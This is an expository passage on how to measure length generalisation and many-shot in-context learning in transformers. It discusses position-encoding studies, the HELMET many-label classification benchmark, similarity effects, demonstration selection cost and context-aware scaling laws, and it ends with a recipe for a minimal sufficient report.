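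### A worked case with nine encodings and five seeds

Altabaa and colleagues, who compared nine position codes on synthetic tasks, used a detailed scoring procedure.

1. Each network trains on 8,192 inputs, divided equally among sizes 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32.
2. The test uses 1,024 new inputs at each of 19 sizes: the five training sizes and 14 larger ones, from 48 to 256.
3. Accuracy a becomes (a − b) / (1 − b), where b is the accuracy of the best constant answer.
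4. A run passes a size if this rescaled accuracy reaches 90%. Its horizon is the largest size up to which it passes every tested size.
5. The nine codes and three network sizes make 27 configurations, each with five seeds. A seed sets the random starting weights, and the researchers credit each configuration with the horizon of its best seed.
6. A task counts as easy if any configuration reaches size 256.

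Size here means the length of one input, such as the number of bits, so the study tests length generalisation and not example count.

The rescaling in step 3 matters on the majority task, where the network decides whether at least half the bits are ones. Because ties count as yes, always answering yes is correct 64% of the time at size 8 and 52% at size 256. An accuracy of 70% at both sizes therefore becomes 17% at size 8 and 37% at size 256 after rescaling.

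A run gets credit only if it passes all five training sizes. This rule excludes networks that do well on long inputs but fail on short ones, and few of the other studies impose it. The largest test size is 256, so no extrapolation ratio can exceed 8. A mean over the 14 sizes above the training range would mostly reflect performance on very long inputs, because eight of them are more than four times the training maximum.

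Crediting the best seed suits the question that Altabaa and colleagues ask, which is whether training can find a solution that works at every length, because one success is enough to show that it can. Someone choosing a position code needs to know how a typical run performs, which can be very different. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.2, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time. If each of the 135 runs on a task had only a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 74% of the time.

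Recognising brackets of unlimited depth counts as easy for length generalisation, although only one of 135 runs succeeded, using a medium-sized network without positional encoding. In a separate experiment, networks were trained and tested at the same size, using only one architecture, with RoPE. The task counts as hard there because no network solved it beyond size 64. Together, the two ratings suggest that generalising to longer bracket sequences is easier than learning them, but the first rating comes from a much wider search.

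Five of the 27 configurations reached 256 on the task of finding an earlier occurrence of a token and repeating what followed. A network can fail on long inputs because it never learned the task on its training inputs, rather than because it failed to generalise. On parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones is odd, networks scored only 50% to 59% on their training inputs at size 8, so position codes cannot be the main obstacle.

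### Classification with many labels

Language-model studies often measure example count with text classification. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, built a benchmark with five such tasks.

| Task | Labels |
|---|---|
| TREC coarse (type of question) | 6 |
| TREC fine (type of question) | 50 |
| NLU (user's intent) | 68 |
| BANKING77 (intent of a bank customer) | 77 |
| CLINC150 (user's intent) | 151 |

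They add demonstrations until the prompt reaches a chosen length, up to 128,000 tokens, with the same number for each label. They also replace the label names with numbers, so a model must learn what each label means from the prompt instead of guessing from its name.

Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, used HELMET to test Focal Attention, which sharpens attention by multiplying every score by a constant (2.5 in their main models). They trained two models of 2.7 billion parameters on 315 billion tokens, one with Focal Attention and one without, then fine-tuned both on sequences of 32,768 tokens. On prompts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model with Focal Attention did much better on the many-label tasks, and its accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations.

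The comparison usefully keeps architecture and training the same, but the sharpened model was also better on ordinary short benchmarks, averaging 58.0 against 55.8 on seven common-sense tasks. Its higher curve at every length could therefore reflect a better model overall. Its lead would have to grow with the number of demonstrations to show that it uses them better. The 64,000-token test is the only one longer than the fine-tuning length, and it is only twice as long.

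### Label coverage and similar examples

Adding demonstrations in a many-label task also shows the model more of the labels. If 151 labels are equally common and the demonstrations are chosen at random, the probability that the query's label appears in the prompt is 28% with 50 demonstrations, 63% with 150 and 96% with 500. A model that answered correctly whenever the right label had appeared, and never otherwise, would have these same accuracies without learning anything further about any label.

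HELMET's balanced prompts include every label sooner, at 151 demonstrations. That is about 3,000 to 4,000 tokens, at the 20 to 27 tokens per demonstration that Khatri and colleagues report for similar tasks. Gains on longer prompts must then come from more examples of each label.

Seeing a label more often can help the model form a better idea of the whole task, or simply make the prompt more likely to contain an example close to the query. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates these two effects with the sample learning ratio. At each prompt length, this is the model's score without the 10% of demonstrations least similar to the query, divided by its score without the 10% most similar. For example, accuracies of 80% and 64% give a ratio of 1.25. The paper averages the ratio over seven lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

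The ratio was high for classification and close to 1 for mathematics and summarising. Removing similar examples can also remove a label from the prompt, so as a check Zou and colleagues replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Classification still had the higher ratio. On BANKING77 and CLINC150, two large models scored almost the same with only the most similar 10% of the demonstrations as with all of them, especially on long prompts. Finding the nearest example and using its label is a useful skill, but a model can do this while making little use of the other 90% of the demonstrations.

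Zou and colleagues therefore score the five tasks where similar examples matter most separately from the eleven where they do not. The table gives the scores of two models from 2024.

| Model and task group | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | Mean of eight lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, similar examples matter | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2-72B, similar examples matter | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 62.9 |
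| Llama-3.1-70B, other tasks | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-72B, other tasks | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 |

Between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens, both models' scores doubled on the first group and barely changed on the second. If a benchmark included only many-label classification, both models would appear to learn steadily from more examples. On the second group, Llama's mean score across lengths is higher than Qwen's, even though Llama lost two thirds of its score at the longest length.

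The number of tokens in a prompt is an unreliable guide to the number of examples. The researchers counted up to 7,252 demonstrations of CLINC150 in a 128,000-token prompt, but only 220 of a news-summarising task. When a dataset ran out of examples, they repeated earlier ones to fill the prompt, so some longer prompts held more tokens but no new information.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) notes that earlier many-shot work relied heavily on classification tasks without reasoning, and adds mathematics problems and questions about long stories. It extracts the answer from the model's free text and requires an exact match with the reference, so format errors can again account for part of a drop in scores on long prompts.

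### Selection, cost and order

How accuracy changes with the number of demonstrations depends on how researchers select them. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested two Gemini models with 0 to 200 demonstrations in steps of 50. On TREC with 50 labels, accuracy hardly changed beyond 50 demonstrations when they chose the ones most similar to each query. With random demonstrations, accuracy kept rising, especially between 150 and 200. Similarity selection had already put the most useful examples among the first 50, so the plateau doesn't necessarily mean the models failed to use more examples.

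Selecting demonstrations for each query also takes more computation than reusing a stored set. If the demonstrations take 10,000 tokens and the query 100, answering from the stored set requires about 1 million attention scores per head in each layer, while processing a newly selected set requires 102 million. Methods compared at equal example counts can therefore differ a hundredfold in computation. Golchin and colleagues combine the two approaches by adding 20 demonstrations similar to the query to a stored set of random ones. If those 20 take 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens, the number of attention scores is 11 million. Their combined methods matched or beat the strongest alternative.

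Golchin and colleagues treat the order of demonstrations as negligible in prompts this long, based on *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, but did not test this themselves. Order matters with few demonstrations, so a study that covers both short and long prompts should shuffle the demonstrations several times and report the spread of results.

### Scaling laws that include context

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts performance from quantities such as training compute. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, add the length of the prompt:

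performance = [1 − exp(−A (C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B (n/n₀)^β)] × penalty

Here C is the training compute and n is the prompt length in tokens. The penalty is a factor that is near 1 when the prompt fits in the model's context window and near 0 when it doesn't. The other six letters are constants fitted for each task.

The law was fitted to 12 versions of Llama-2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters and context windows of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, extended with YaRN. The prompts held up to 511 demonstrations. Results were grouped by number of demonstrations, with each group's average length used as n, so the law cannot separate the effect of more examples from that of more tokens. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.0 point on arithmetic, 3.7 on common sense and 0.7 on translation. On models outside the fit, most errors were near or below 5 points, but the law underestimated one small model's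 common-sense score by 26 points.

The law assumes much of what a test of long-prompt designs is meant to find out. Its second factor can only rise with n, so the law cannot represent accuracy that peaks and then falls inside the window. The window enters only through the penalty, so for short prompts the law predicts nearly the same accuracy before and after an extension. On the retrieval benchmark RULER, which was not part of the fit, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 82.2% on 4,000-token prompts with its original window and 74.6% after extension to 32,000. A loss that large is easy to measure directly, but many short-context losses are only a few points, about as large as the law's errors.

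The RULER scores also show that a model's stated window is a poor denominator for an extrapolation ratio. On 32,000-token prompts, the version with a 32,000-token window scored 31.7%, while the one with a 64,000-token window scored 53.0%. The first model therefore did poorly even on prompts within its stated window.

### The smallest sufficient report

For in-context regression, ten training runs can support a claim of "more examples, no short-context loss": five seeds with the new design and five without, with everything else the same. A suitable set-up has 20 unknowns and noisy answers, trains on 1 to 40 demonstrations, and tests on new rules at 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. The error of least squares falls from 2.05σ² at 40 demonstrations to 1.14σ² at 160, which leaves room for improvement. The report should plot the error of every seed next to that of ridge regression. The claim holds if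 three conditions are met:

- At 80 and 160 demonstrations, the error is lower than the same network's error at 40 and stays close to ridge regression.
- At 5 to 40 demonstrations, the error exceeds that of the runs without the design by no more than a margin fixed in advance.
- The same trained networks satisfy both conditions, with no separate checkpoint or setting for long prompts.

A language-model study needs the same curves and some additional controls. It has to state which of the three short-prompt baselines it uses and how many tokens and demonstrations the training prompts contained. Every label should appear even in the shortest prompt, and at least one task should require more than the nearest examples. The study should also test a prompt padded to the same length with neutral text and one that simply contains fewer demonstrations, to separate the effect of adding examples from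 the effect of adding tokens.

Comparing two models also takes enough test questions, because a small test can miss a real loss in accuracy. With 200 questions per model, as Zou and colleagues sampled for each task, and an accuracy near 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models is about 9 points either way. Narrowing it to 1 point takes about 16,000 questions per model, or fewer if both models answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes.
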